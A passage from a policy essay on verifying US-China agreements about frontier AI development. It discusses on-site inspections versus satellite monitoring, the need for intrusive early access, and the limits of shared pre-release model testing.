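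Strong protection for secrets would reduce what inspectors could learn. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up nuclear agreements until the early 1970s. The two sides then settled for monitoring each other from outside, with satellites and other intelligence. Under MIRI's draft treaty, similarly, neither side may interfere with the other's monitoring. Satellites could help find large undeclared data centres without anyone entering China, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

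*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical access to data centres can often make up for technical methods that are not ready. An early agreement would therefore need more intrusive visits than a later one. China has been most comfortable with less intrusive visits, so it might be more likely to consent if negotiators waited for better monitoring technology. But by the time that technology worked, the models that the agreement was meant to control might already exist.

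A smaller step would be for the two countries to agree on a common set of tests, run them on their own models, and let experts from the other country watch. Both governments have come close to proposing this. Bessent wants to exchange methods for testing models before release, and China's 2025 plan suggests mutual recognition of safety assessments. Companies could protect their weights, and officials would gain some practice in hosting AI experts from a rival country. But the tests would catch very little deliberate cheating, because a company could hide a stronger model and submit a weaker one.
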